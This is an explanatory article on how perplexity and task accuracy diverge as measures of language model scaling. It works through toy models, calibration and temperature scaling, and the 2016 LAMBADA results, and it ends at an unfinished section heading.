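# Perplexity and task accuracy as measures of language model scaling: LAMBADA and other cases where they diverge

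## What perplexity and accuracy measure

Perplexity depends on how much probability a language model gives to the text that actually comes next, while accuracy is the share of items on which the model's chosen answer is exactly right. Both tend to improve as models get larger and are trained on more text, but perplexity can fall several-fold while accuracy gains a few points or nothing. The best-documented case is LAMBADA, a 2016 benchmark in which a model has to supply the missing last word of a short passage. People use both scores to judge whether scaling models up is still worthwhile, so their conclusion can depend on which score they look at.

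### How a model assigns probabilities

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The fixed list of tokens available to a model is its vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. At each point in a text, the model uses everything so far to give every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to 1.

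Many words span several tokens, and the probability of such a word is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. If a tokenizer splits "lighthouse" into "light" and "house", and the model assigns 0.2 to "light" and 0.9 to "house" after "light", the whole word has a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The same rule applies to a sentence or a book, but in practice the software adds logarithms instead of multiplying, because the product for a long text is too small for a computer to store as an ordinary number. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, describe how their widely used testing library appends the answer to the prompt, runs the model once over the whole string, and sums the log-probabilities of the answer tokens.

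### Loss and perplexity

Cross-entropy loss, or simply loss, is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct text. For a text of N tokens, where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token, p₂ the probability of the second given the first, and so on:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

The unit of loss is the nat when the logarithms are natural. Some papers use base-2 logarithms and report the loss in bits, which gives the same perplexity as long as they raise 2, rather than e, to the power of the loss.

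If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/32, the values of −ln p are 0.69, 2.08, 2.08 and 3.47. Their average is 2.08, so the perplexity is e^2.08, or 8. A model that gave every correct token a probability of exactly 1/8 would get the same score, so a perplexity of 8 is roughly the uncertainty of picking at random among eight tokens. Lower is better, and 1 would mean certainty about every token. Because of the logarithm, perplexity heavily penalizes giving a correct token a very low probability. If the last probability drops from 1/32 to 1/1,024 and the other three stay the same, perplexity rises from 8 to 19.

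### Accuracy

To compute accuracy, one takes the model's top prediction, the answer to which it gives the highest probability, and checks it against the correct one. Here is a passage with its last word missing:

"Nadia had lent her brother the ladder in spring and heard nothing since. In October the gutter came loose. She rang him and asked for her ___."

Suppose the correct word is "ladder", and a model gives it a probability of 0.30, gives "tools" 0.40, and spreads the rest over other words. Perplexity on this word is 1/0.30, or about 3.3, and accuracy is 0 because the top prediction is "tools". If the model kept "ladder" at 0.30 but gave "tools" only 0.20, spreading the difference thinly over the other words, "ladder" would become the top prediction and accuracy would rise to 1. Perplexity would still be about 3.3, because it depends only on the probability of the correct word, while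 accuracy depends only on whether any other word has a higher probability.

Over many passages, accuracy is the share in which the model's top-ranked word is correct, and perplexity is calculated from the average loss. If the first model, which ranked "tools" first, assigns a probability of 0.60 to the correct word of a second passage, its accuracy over the two passages is 50% and its perplexity is 2.4.

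Words of several tokens need a further rule. *GLM* (Du, Qian and colleagues, 2021) counts a LAMBADA answer as correct only when the model gets every token of the word right. This amounts to greedy decoding, in which the model takes the most probable token at each step, and greedy decoding doesn't always find the most probable word. Suppose "light" has a probability of 0.35 and "harbour", a single token, has 0.30. Greedy decoding starts with "light". If "house" is then the most probable next token, at 0.5, the answer is "lighthouse", whose total probability is 0.175, compared with 0.30 for "harbour".

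Perplexity is also calculated from probabilities, whereas accuracy needs only an answer and so can be measured directly in people. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 participants guess the next token of web text 18,530 times. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for OpenAI's GPT-3 on the same dataset. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so the researchers estimated human perplexity indirectly by asking which of two tokens was likelier. Outsiders who test commercial models face a similar obstacle. Biderman and colleagues point out that many companies' interfaces hide or restrict the model's probabilities, so testers have to grade the text it generates instead.

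### Perplexity per token, per word and per byte

A perplexity figure means little without its unit. Researchers divide the total loss on a text by the number of tokens, words, or bytes (the unit of computer storage, one per ordinary English letter). *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (Choe, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2019) observes that the total is the same whichever unit they choose. This makes it possible to convert between units. Perplexity per word, for example, is e raised to the product of the loss per byte and the average number of bytes per word.

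Converting perplexity from per byte to per token or per word makes the difference between two models look larger. *zip2zip* (2025) reports per-byte perplexities of 1.88 and 1.82 on multilingual web text for two of Microsoft's Phi models, with 4 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). If a token averages four bytes and a word six, the same results are 12.5 and 11.0 per token, or 44 and 36 per word.

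Per-token figures are also hard to compare when models use different tokenizers. An untrained model spreads its probability about evenly over its vocabulary, so its perplexity per token is about the size of the vocabulary. Two untrained models with vocabularies of 1,000 and 100,000 tokens would therefore score about 1,000 and 100,000, though neither has learned anything. The usual remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes instead of tokens. This helps, but *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that the result still depends on the tokenizer. A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but a higher loss per token, and the two effects don't cancel. On English web text, untrained models got their best per-byte score with a vocabulary of about 24,000. This happens because tokenizers also learn from data. They turn common strings into single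 tokens, which lowers the loss on common text even before the model is trained.

This has little effect on accuracy. Schaeffer and Koyejo scored untrained models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by the letter of the correct option. Loss ranged from 4.3 to 10.0 bits per byte depending on the vocabulary, but accuracy stayed at 22.95%, the share of questions whose first option is correct. The problem persists after training. Across 85 versions of one network that differed in their tokenizers, loss per byte on a benchmark's own text was a poor predictor of the score on that benchmark. A reliable predictor would have a correlation near −1, but the correlation was −0.30 on grade-school mathematics problems and +0.02 on a grammar test. Loss depends on every character of the reference answer, including the choice between equally good wordings, but most of these details don't affect a task score.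 Comparisons are therefore cleanest between models that share a tokenizer.

### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

When someone reports that perplexity and accuracy diverge, they may be making either of two comparisons.

Comparison (a) takes both scores from the same items. On LAMBADA, it compares accuracy on the target words, which are the words the model must predict, with perplexity on those words alone. Shlegeris and colleagues made a similar comparison on passages from the Pile, a large public collection of training text, but treated every token as a target. On validation passages, which the models had not trained on, GPT-Neo-125M (125 million parameters) had a perplexity of 29.3 and an accuracy of 48.3%, while GPT-J-6B (6 billion) had a perplexity of 12.5 and an accuracy of 58.0%. Perplexity fell by more than half, and accuracy rose by just under ten points. The margins on these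 perplexities are wide (±11 for the smaller model), but the pattern is the same on passages from the training set, where the margins are narrow. There, perplexity fell from 22.8 to 9.6 and accuracy rose from 48.1% to 57.9%.

These figures also show that accuracy is not the reciprocal of perplexity. GPT-J-6B has a perplexity of 12.5, whose reciprocal is 8%, but it is right more than half the time. The model predicts the many easy tokens in running text correctly and with high confidence, while a minority of very surprising tokens accounts for much of the loss.

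Comparison (b) is between perplexity over all the tokens of a corpus and accuracy on a different task. Du and colleagues, for example, reported perplexity on about 20 million tokens of books and Wikipedia alongside accuracy on LAMBADA. If perplexity improves and accuracy doesn't, the cause could be the change of metric or the change of text. Corpus perplexity averages over commas, articles and the second halves of names, while LAMBADA tests only final words that require the whole passage to predict. If a model got much better at predicting commas but no better at predicting those final words, its perplexity would improve on the corpus but not on LAMBADA, so the gap would appear even without a change of metric. Comparison (a) removes that ambiguity. Most forecasts of benchmark scores from loss rely on comparison (b), which is one reason to be careful with them.

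### Loss scaling laws and irreducible loss

A loss scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its training data or the computing power spent on it. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, give it this form:

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

Here x is the resource, and L∞, x₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. The first term, L∞, is the irreducible loss, which scaling cannot remove. The second term is a power law, so each doubling of x shrinks it by the same factor.

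Irreducible loss exists because text has more than one acceptable continuation. Suppose that after "She poured herself a cup of" the next word is "tea" half the time, "coffee" 30% of the time and "water" 20%. A perfect model, which gives exactly these probabilities, has an average loss of 1.03 nats and a perplexity of 2.8, the lowest any model can achieve. Its accuracy is 50%, because the best it can do is guess "tea" every time. Any loss above the minimum is called reducible loss. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) writes it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two agree.

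How large the irreducible part is for real text is hard to say, because nobody has a perfect model to measure. In 2020 Henighan and colleagues could not get a meaningful estimate for language even from the largest models of the day. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula with one term for the number of parameters N and one for the number of training tokens D:

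L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The constant 1.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 5.4 per token. With 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a perplexity of 7.7 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 6.9 for one with 70 billion, so a tenfold increase in size closes about a third of the gap to 5.4. For web text from August 2026, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use an irreducible loss of 0.317 nats per byte, within a range of 0.260 to 0.334. This corresponds to a perplexity of 1.37 per byte, or about 3.6 for a four-byte token. The two estimates needn't agree, because the text and tokens differ from those used in 2022, but the lowest possible perplexity is well above 1 in both.

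Such laws are useful for planning. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained word-prediction models on growing shares of a billion-word dataset and found that each doubling of the data cut the loss by about 4.4%. They argued that developers can use curves this regular to judge in advance whether more data or computing power is worth buying. But users care about right answers, so a formula for loss is of limited use to them unless task scores also follow a predictable curve. Sometimes they do. Henighan and colleagues took models that predict images pixel by pixel and trained them further to name the object in a picture. Classification loss kept falling along a power law as the models grew, even at sizes where the original prediction loss had nearly flattened out. The last small reductions in prediction loss may have reflected much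 of what the models needed to learn for classification.

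## Why perplexity can fall while accuracy stands still

Perplexity can fall several-fold without any increase in the number of right answers. We can see how by imagining five models that each predict the missing last word of ten short passages, where every missing word is a single token.

Model A gives the correct word a probability of 0.5 on six of ten passages and spreads the other half thinly over many words, so it gets those six right. On the other four, it ranks a wrong word first and gives the correct one a probability of only 0.0001. Its loss is (6 × 0.693 + 4 × 9.210)/10, or 4.10 nats, and its perplexity is about 60. Model B is identical on the six, but on the four it gives the correct word a probability of 0.01. This is a hundred times higher but still far below the probability of the top-ranked word, and the model's perplexity is about 9.6. Model C matches Model B on the four and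 raises the correct word's probability on the six from 0.5 to 0.9, which brings perplexity down to about 6.7. All three models have an accuracy of 60% because they rank the correct word first on the same six passages.

Accuracy can also rise sharply while perplexity barely changes. Model D gets the same six passages right, but in two others it gives the correct word a probability of 0.30 and a wrong word 0.31. Model E raises the correct word to 0.32 in both and leaves the wrong word at 0.31. Accuracy rises by 20 percentage points, while perplexity falls by about 1.3%.

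| Model | Probability of the correct word | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 on six, 0.0001 on four | 60% | 60.3 |
| B | 0.5 on six, 0.01 on four | 60% | 9.6 |
| C | 0.9 on six, 0.01 on four | 60% | 6.7 |
| D | 0.5 on six, 0.30 on two, 0.01 on two | 60% | 4.84 |
| E | 0.5 on six, 0.32 on two, 0.01 on two | 80% | 4.78 |

Perplexity can fall because a model's errors become less extreme (A to B), because it grows more confident where it is already right (B to C), or because it turns near misses into correct answers (D to E). Only the last of these changes accuracy, and the size of the change depends on how often the correct answer is just below the model's top choice. If the correct answer is far below the top choice in most of the model's errors on a benchmark, perplexity can improve a great deal before accuracy does.

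### Why the worst predictions dominate

Perplexity is the reciprocal of the geometric mean of the N probabilities, or 1 divided by the Nth root of their product. If one of those probabilities grows by a factor k, perplexity shrinks by a factor k^(1/N), whatever the starting value. Only a small probability can grow by a large factor. Raising a probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 multiplies it by 100. With ten passages, each such change divides perplexity by 1.58, and four of them divide it by 6.3. A probability of 0.5 can at most double, so complete certainty on all six of Model A's right answers would divide its perplexity by only 1.52.

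The ordinary average of the correct word's probability barely changes from Model A (0.300) to Model B (0.304), then rises to 0.544 in Model C. Perplexity, by contrast, falls almost entirely between A and B. The four wrong answers account for 90% of Model A's total loss and 97% of Model C's. If a model gave just one correct word a probability of zero, its perplexity would be infinite, however good its other nine predictions were.

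### How far one score limits the other

The two scores are not completely independent. When a model gets a word wrong, some other word has at least as much probability as the correct one. The two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so the correct word has at most 1/2. Each wrong answer therefore adds at least ln 2, or 0.693, to the total loss, and a right answer adds at least 0. If E is the share of wrong answers, then:

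loss ≥ E × ln 2

E ≤ loss / ln 2 = log₂(perplexity)

A model with a target-word perplexity of 1.1 is wrong on at most 14% of the items. This limit rises to 58% at a perplexity of 1.5 and to 100% at 2, where perplexity no longer guarantees any accuracy. For example, a model that always gives the correct word a probability of 0.49 and one wrong word 0.51 has a perplexity of 2.04 and an accuracy of zero. The limits also hold for words of several tokens under greedy decoding, provided that perplexity is calculated per word. If greedy decoding gets a word wrong, at least one token of the correct word had a probability of 1/2 or less, so the whole word did too.

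A model can also have high perplexity and perfect accuracy. Suppose a model with GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives them all almost the same probability, but always gives the correct one slightly more. Its accuracy is 100%, even though its perplexity is about 50,000.

The bound also gives the lowest perplexity possible at a given accuracy. At 60% accuracy, that is 2^0.4, or 1.32, and there is no upper limit. Successors to Model C could therefore lower perplexity from 6.7 to 1.32 without getting one more answer right. The bound is no use on running text, because Hoffmann and colleagues estimate the lowest achievable perplexity there at 5.4 per token, well above 2.

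### Changing perplexity without changing an answer

It is possible to change a model's perplexity while leaving every one of its top predictions alone. The last layer of a language model produces a raw score for each token, called a logit. A function called the softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it evens out the probabilities, and lowering it concentrates them on the top token. Dividing every logit by the same positive number keeps them in the same order, so the top token is the same at every temperature.

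Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, note an equivalent recipe: raise each probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Take three words with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At T = 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, and at T = 0.5 they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. If the correct word is the leading one, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 improves perplexity on it from 1.7 to 1.3. If the correct word is in second place, the same change worsens perplexity from 3.3 to 5.1. Accuracy stays the same in both cases. (With words of several tokens, greedy decoding still gives the same answer, although the ranking of complete words can change.)

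The effect can be large in real networks. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) studied calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. One of their networks, a 110-layer image classifier called a ResNet, was much too confident on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. They chose the temperature that gave the lowest loss on a separate set of images, then measured the network again on the test images. Loss fell from 1.498 to 1.044, lowering perplexity from 4.5 to 2.8, while the error rate stayed at 27.83%.

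That adjustment also changes how the ResNet compares with LeNet, a much smaller and older network that misclassified 44.92% of the same images. Before the adjustment, the ResNet's perplexity was 4.5 and LeNet's was 5.3, so the ResNet's advantage looked much smaller than its accuracy would suggest. Using the best temperature for each network lowered the ResNet's perplexity to 2.8 but LeNet's only to 5.2, because LeNet was already well calibrated.

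Guo and colleagues also tried histogram binning, which sorts predictions into groups by confidence and replaces each group's confidence with its observed success rate. Unlike temperature scaling, it can change which answer the model ranks first. On the ResNet, it lowered perplexity from 4.5 to 4.2 but also lowered accuracy from 72.2% to 65.2%.

Loss and accuracy can also diverge during training. In another run on CIFAR-100, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test loss rose. Guo and colleagues suggest that this happens because a network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can lower its training loss further only by becoming more confident. Some of that confidence is misplaced on new images, which raises the test loss.

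Mattei and Loureiro prove that if a model gets every item right, lowering the temperature toward zero keeps reducing the loss, and perplexity approaches 1. If the model gets even one item wrong, extreme confidence raises the loss on that item by more than it lowers the loss on the others, so the loss is lowest at a single temperature above zero. They also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes the model's answers.

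Mattei and Loureiro report that language models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, the initial training on general text, but that later reinforcement learning (training by reward) and step-by-step reasoning damage this calibration. Part of the perplexity gap between a pretrained model and its chat version may therefore come from a difference in confidence that could be corrected by adjusting a single number.

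### Proper scoring rules

A good reason to use a measure that depends on the exact probabilities is that it can reward forecasters for reporting what they believe. A scoring rule scores a forecast once the outcome is known. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters can never expect a better score than they would get by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if any other report has a worse expected score. They trace the idea back to at least 1952.

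Log loss is strictly proper, so perplexity is lowest in expectation only when the model's probabilities are the true ones. In the earlier example of a cup of tea (50%), coffee (30%) or water (20%), a model with the true probabilities has a perplexity of 2.8. The perplexity is 4.7 for a model that gives tea 90% and the others 5% each, and 3.0 for one that gives tea 34% and the others 33% each.

All three models guess "tea" and are right half the time. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) points out that accuracy is not strictly proper, because changing the probabilities doesn't affect it as long as the predicted labels stay the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that accuracy is not a proper scoring rule at all. This is right when a threshold turns a probability into a yes or no. If a filter deletes email only when the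 probability of spam is above 0.7, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.6 can expect higher accuracy by reporting 0.8. But when the answer is the most probable word, no other probabilities give higher expected accuracy than the true ones, so accuracy is proper by Gneiting and Raftery's definition, though not strictly proper.

If a model's probabilities are the true ones, its expected accuracy is at least 1/perplexity, which is also a tighter link between the two scores than the log₂ bound. On any passage, the model's chance of being right equals its top probability, and its expected loss is at least minus the logarithm of that probability, since no word has a higher one. The inequality still holds after averaging over passages. At a perplexity of 8, such a model should be right at least 12.5% of the time. If a model falls well short of this on a large test, some of its probabilities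 must be wrong.

The worst predictions dominate perplexity because of the logarithm, not because the score is strictly proper. The Brier score is also strictly proper, but it uses the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. For a yes-or-no forecast it can never exceed 1, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide* points out, whereas log loss grows without limit as a model becomes confidently wrong. The correct word's contribution to the Brier score, (1 − p)², averages 0.550 for Model A, 0.542 for Model B and 0.398 for Model C. By this measure, the improvement from A to B is much smaller than the improvement from B to C, which is the reverse of what perplexity shows, and accuracy is the same for all three models.

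### Ranks and confidence in real models

Invented models cannot show which of the three routes real ones take as they grow. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, have some evidence on this. For each token of a test text they counted how many other tokens the model ranked above the correct one. A count of 0 means that the top prediction was right. They then split the loss exactly into three terms:

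loss = −Σ p_e ln p_e + Σ p_e ln(p_e/q_e) − ln C

Here p_e is the share of tokens whose count is e. The other quantities use the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct tokens, computed separately for each count. C is the sum of these means, and q_e is the mean for count e divided by C. The first term, which the paper calls error-entropy, depends only on ranks, so changing the temperature doesn't affect it. The other two terms depend on the probabilities themselves.

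Yan and colleagues measured 32 models whose sizes spanned five orders of magnitude. Error-entropy made up roughly 80–90% of the loss in small models and a smaller share in large ones. As models grew, error-entropy fell along a power law, while the terms that depend on confidence showed no consistent trend. The paper concludes that error-entropy is the only part of the loss that truly scales, but the evidence is suggestive rather than decisive. On Wikipedia text, a power law explained 86% of the variation in error-entropy across all the models and 84% of the variation in the ordinary loss. On web text, it fit the ordinary loss slightly better than error-entropy for two of the three model families.

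If the finding holds, much of the improvement from scaling comes from correct tokens moving up the ranking, not just from better-adjusted confidence. This needn't raise accuracy, because when the correct token climbs from fortieth place to fifth, the model's top prediction is still wrong. Error-entropy can't substitute for accuracy either, since it measures how varied the ranks are. If a model always ranked the correct token second, its error-entropy and accuracy would both be zero. Its loss would still be at least ln 2, as the log₂ bound requires, and all of it would come from the confidence term.

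The distinction between rank and probability also matters when people compress models. Compression can lower the probability of every answer option by a similar factor, which worsens perplexity but keeps the options in order. In *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, Xu (2026) compressed models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and compared perplexity on Wikipedia text with accuracy on multiple-choice tasks. The correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.77 on HellaSwag, where the model picks the likeliest ending to a passage, to 0.20 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Part of the mismatch may come from measuring perplexity and accuracy on different text.

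### Confident mistakes with almost perfect perplexity

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove that a model can fail at a task while its perplexity comes arbitrarily close to 1. In their task, the model reads a string of zeros and ones followed by a stop symbol and has to copy the string exactly.

The theorem assumes a decoder-only Transformer, the design behind most large language models, which predicts each token from those before it. The model must encode the positions of tokens in a way that meets a technical condition called compactness, as most current methods do. It must decode greedily and never assign a probability of exactly zero. There must also be an infinite string of bits whose first n bits the model copies correctly for every n, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, with γ below 1/2. Under these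 assumptions, for every sufficiently long length there is another string that the model copies wrongly, on which its loss is at most slightly above −ln(1 − γ). If γ is 0, meaning the model copies the infinite string with complete certainty, perplexity on the miscopied strings tends to 1 as they get longer.

The proof takes a long string that the model copies correctly and flips one bit. In an earlier theorem, Pasten and colleagues (2025) showed that such a Transformer gives nearly the same output for two inputs of equal length that end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough share of positions. One bit is a small enough share of a long enough string, so the model wrongly writes out the original string instead of the altered one. The loss is high at the flipped bit, but averaging divides it by the length of the string.

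Suppose the string has 1,000 bits, and the model gives the flipped bit a probability of one in a million and each of the others 0.999. The model gets the copy wrong even though its perplexity per bit is only 1.015.

This doesn't contradict the log₂ bound, because perplexity here is measured per bit while correctness depends on the whole string. The model gets 99.9% of the bits right. Scoring the string as a single item, as LAMBADA does with its target word, would make the failure obvious, because the model gives the correct string a probability of about one in 2.7 million. So the theorem is mainly about averaging over long answers, as the paper largely accepts, and it matters most for tasks where one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. It shows that at least one such string exists at every sufficiently large length, but it doesn't establish how common these strings are.

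The researchers tested this effect on Gemma 3 4B, one of Google's open models, and on a small Transformer trained only to copy. They compared a string of zeros with the same string ending in a 1. As the strings got longer, the losses on the two converged, while the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply. The results for Gemma were noisy, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early.

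The paper's other argument has nothing to do with length. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with the same confidence c every time and is right on a share a of them. Its loss is:

loss = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

On a two-choice task, a model that is right 50% of the time with a confidence of 0.6 has a perplexity of 2.04, while a model that is right 70% of the time with a confidence of 0.9 has a perplexity of 2.15. Choosing by perplexity would therefore favor the less accurate model. A model with a confidence of 0.9 has to be right about 72% of the time to match the first model's perplexity. As confidence approaches 1, the accuracy required approaches 100%.

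A less accurate model can also have lower perplexity if it is more confident. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time with a confidence of only 0.6, which gives it a perplexity of 1.74. A second model that is right 85% of the time with a confidence of 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.54, and it would keep the lower perplexity until its accuracy fell to 76%. Veličković and colleagues call such cases an "unjustified free lunch". They arise when a model is more accurate than its confidence implies, so that raising its confidence improves its probabilities enough to outweigh the extra mistakes.

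Real models aren't equally confident on every question, so the researchers also looked for such reversals in a trained network. They trained a Transformer to say whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, loss and task score had a correlation of −0.94, so choosing a copy by perplexity would have worked well. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, meaning that copies with worse perplexity tended to score better. The copy with the best score had one of the worst perplexities and was among the most confident. This was one small network on a task where Transformers are known to generalize poorly to longer inputs, so we can't tell from it how often the same thing happens on ordinary text. The risk is greatest when the test items differ from the training data, because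 a model may then stay confident when its probabilities are no longer accurate.

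## LAMBADA in 2016: large perplexity differences at zero accuracy

The first published results on LAMBADA resembled those of the invented Models A and B. Perplexity differed more than twentyfold between systems, but their accuracy was the same, at almost zero. Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (*The LAMBADA dataset*, 2016) designed the benchmark to test whether a language model can use a whole passage, not just the few words before the gap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes LAMBADA as widely used.

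### Selecting the passages

The passages come from the Book Corpus, a collection of unpublished novels, so general knowledge and outside sources are of little help. Paperno and colleagues set aside 2,662 novels, about 203 million words, as training text and took the passages from a similar number of other novels. The model has to predict the last word of each passage's final sentence, called the target sentence. The context before the target sentence contains as many complete sentences as it takes to reach 50 tokens, and a whole passage averages about 75 tokens.

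Four simple language models first filtered the passages. A passage was removed if any model gave the target word a probability of 0.00175 or more (about 1 in 571), because the nearby words probably gave the answer away. Paid crowdworkers then tested a random sample of the remaining passages in three steps. First, one person read the whole passage and had to guess the last word, which eliminated about 85% of the sample. Then a second person had to guess it too. Finally, up to ten people saw only the target sentence, with three guesses each, and the passage was removed if any guess was correct. About one passage in 25 passed all three steps, at an average cost of $1.24. The finished benchmark has 10,022 passages, with 4,869 for development (tuning a system) and 5,153 for testing.

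In one published passage, the narrator is afraid of a set of chains and begs not to have to wear them. The target sentence describes Sergei's surprise at the plea and ends "but he put down the ___." The missing word is "chains", but from that sentence alone it could be "gun", "phone" or "glass". To get it right, the reader has to work out from the earlier sentences what the narrator is begging Sergei not to do, and realize that he gives in.

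The word "chains" appears earlier in its passage, as do more than 80% of LAMBADA's targets. Among the passages given to the volunteers, the figure was below 15%. Proper nouns make up 48% of the targets and common nouns 37%. Much of this comes from the selection rule, which required volunteers to guess the exact word, with no credit for a synonym. Two strangers are most likely to do that when the word already appears in the text or when only a name will fit. Some targets have to be inferred, such as "camera" in another passage, where a woman explains that she has already focused and the man only needs to click the shutter.

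### The 2016 results

Paperno and colleagues trained five language models on the novels they had set aside, with a vocabulary of the 60,000 most frequent words. Two were n-gram models, which predict each word from counts of short word sequences, and one of these also had a cache of recent words. The other three were neural networks. A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes one word at a time and keeps a running summary. An LSTM is an RNN built to retain information for longer, and a memory network can access stored parts of the text.

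The researchers also tested the models on a control set of about 5,000 unfiltered passages from the same novels, in the same format. Median rank in the table is the correct word's typical position in the model's ranking of its vocabulary.

| Model | LAMBADA accuracy | LAMBADA perplexity | LAMBADA median rank | Control accuracy | Control perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory network | 0% | 16,318 | 846 | 8.5% | 566 |
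| RNN | 0% | 14,725 | 7,831 | 15.4% | 277 |
| LSTM | 0% | 5,357 | 324 | 21.9% | 149 |
| N-gram | 0.1% | 3,125 | 993 | 19.1% | 285 |
| N-gram with cache | 0.1% | 768 | 87 | 19.1% | 270 |

An accuracy of 0.1% is about five passages out of some 5,000, so accuracy can't distinguish these models, but perplexity can. Spreading probability evenly over the vocabulary would give a perplexity of 60,000, and every model scored lower than that, some by far more than others.

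None of them beat the much cruder method of picking a random capitalized word from the passage, which is right 7.3% of the time because so many of the answers are names. This method ranks first by accuracy but would rank last by perplexity. Its perplexity would be infinite, since it gives a probability of zero to "camera", "chains" and every other answer that isn't a capitalized word in the passage.

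The control results rule out bad training as the explanation. On ordinary passages, the LSTM had a perplexity of 149 and predicted more than a fifth of the last words correctly, but it predicted none of the LAMBADA words. Much of the difference comes from how the LAMBADA passages were selected. Four language models were used for the first round of filtering, and no target word left in the benchmark has a probability of 0.00175 or more under any of them. Each of the four must therefore have a perplexity above 571 on the finished benchmark, and a word that improbable is very rarely a model's top prediction. The five models in the table are different from these four, but some are of the same kinds. Paperno and colleagues say that standard language models were bound to fail "by design".

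People who follow the story find LAMBADA easier than the control passages, the opposite of the pattern in the models of 2016, which got almost no LAMBADA words right. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Broad Context Language Modeling as Reading Comprehension*, had one native English speaker guess the last word of 100 LAMBADA passages and 100 control passages. The annotator got 86 of the LAMBADA words right and 36 of the control words. This is a rough estimate from one person and 200 passages, but the gap is very large.

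Median rank and perplexity can also order models differently. The LSTM had a better median rank for the correct word than the plain n-gram model (324 against 993) but a worse perplexity, probably because its worst misses were more extreme, which raises perplexity without changing the median.

### What the cache changed

A word that has occurred once in a text is likely to occur again. Grave, Joulin and Usunier (2016), in *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache*, give the example of "tiger", which makes up 2.8% of the words in Wikipedia's article on tigers but 0.0037% of Wikipedia as a whole. A cache model exploits this by mixing two sets of probabilities:

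p(w) = (1 − λ) × p_model(w) + λ × p_cache(w)

In the simplest version, p_cache(w) is the share of recent words that are w, and λ is the weight of the cache. Suppose λ is 0.1. Stolcke (2017), in *Unigram Cache Model*, replies to a user who had settled on that weight when tuning a similar model on newspaper text. Suppose also that the n-gram model gives "chains" a probability of 0.0003 and "gun" 0.05. The passage has about 75 words and "chains" is one of them, so p_cache is 1/75, or 0.0133. The mixture gives:

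chains: 0.9 × 0.0003 + 0.1 × 0.0133 = 0.0016

gun: 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045

Perplexity on this word falls from about 3,300 to about 620, but the model's top prediction is still "gun". If the target isn't in the passage, the cache lowers the target's probability by only a tenth.

A rough calculation for the whole benchmark gives a perplexity of about 830 with this cache, close to the measured 768. It assumes that every target started at the plain n-gram's perplexity of 3,125 and that 83% of targets appeared once in their passages. Of the three routes to lower perplexity, this is the one in which errors become less extreme. The correct word's median rank is consistent with this, since it improved from 993 to 87, which still leaves 86 words ranked above it.

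Giving the cache more weight wouldn't have solved the problem, because this kind of cache only counts how often each word has occurred. In the chains passage "me" occurs three times and "chains" once, so the cache assigns "me" a higher probability, even though "he put down the me" is ungrammatical.

Chu and colleagues trained similar models and allowed them to answer only with words from the passage, excluding common words such as "the" and "me". The n-gram model scored 10.7%, the version with a cache 11.8% and the LSTM 9.2%. So the models had some useful information about which words in the passage were more likely. Accuracy over the full vocabulary had not shown this. But they didn't have much, since always choosing the most frequent eligible word in the passage scored 11.7%.

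### Why the benchmark's creators preferred accuracy

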